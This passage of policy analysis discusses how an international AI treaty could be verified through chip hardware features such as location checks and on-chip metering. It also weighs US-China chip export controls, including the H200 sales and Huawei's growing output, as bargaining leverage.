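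*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that even at a declared site, inspectors would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Hardware features could help, and a location check designed to catch smugglers could also be used to help verify a treaty. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the objection that leading AI nations may refuse to put such features in their own chips. China's reaction to the American tracking proposals suggests that it would reject a design imposed by the United States.

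A design that both countries could inspect would have a better chance. Ansari argues that it would only have to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, which is easier than preventing it. But Ansari rates the features a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, among the least developed.

The controls could also give Washington something to trade, such as access to better chips in return for verification. The H200 sales make this look less promising, because Beijing held back most of the chips the United States had approved. Beijing did let some in to train models, so it evidently sees some value in them. That value will fall as Huawei's output grows, and a treaty would then depend on Huawei's cooperation as much as Nvidia's.
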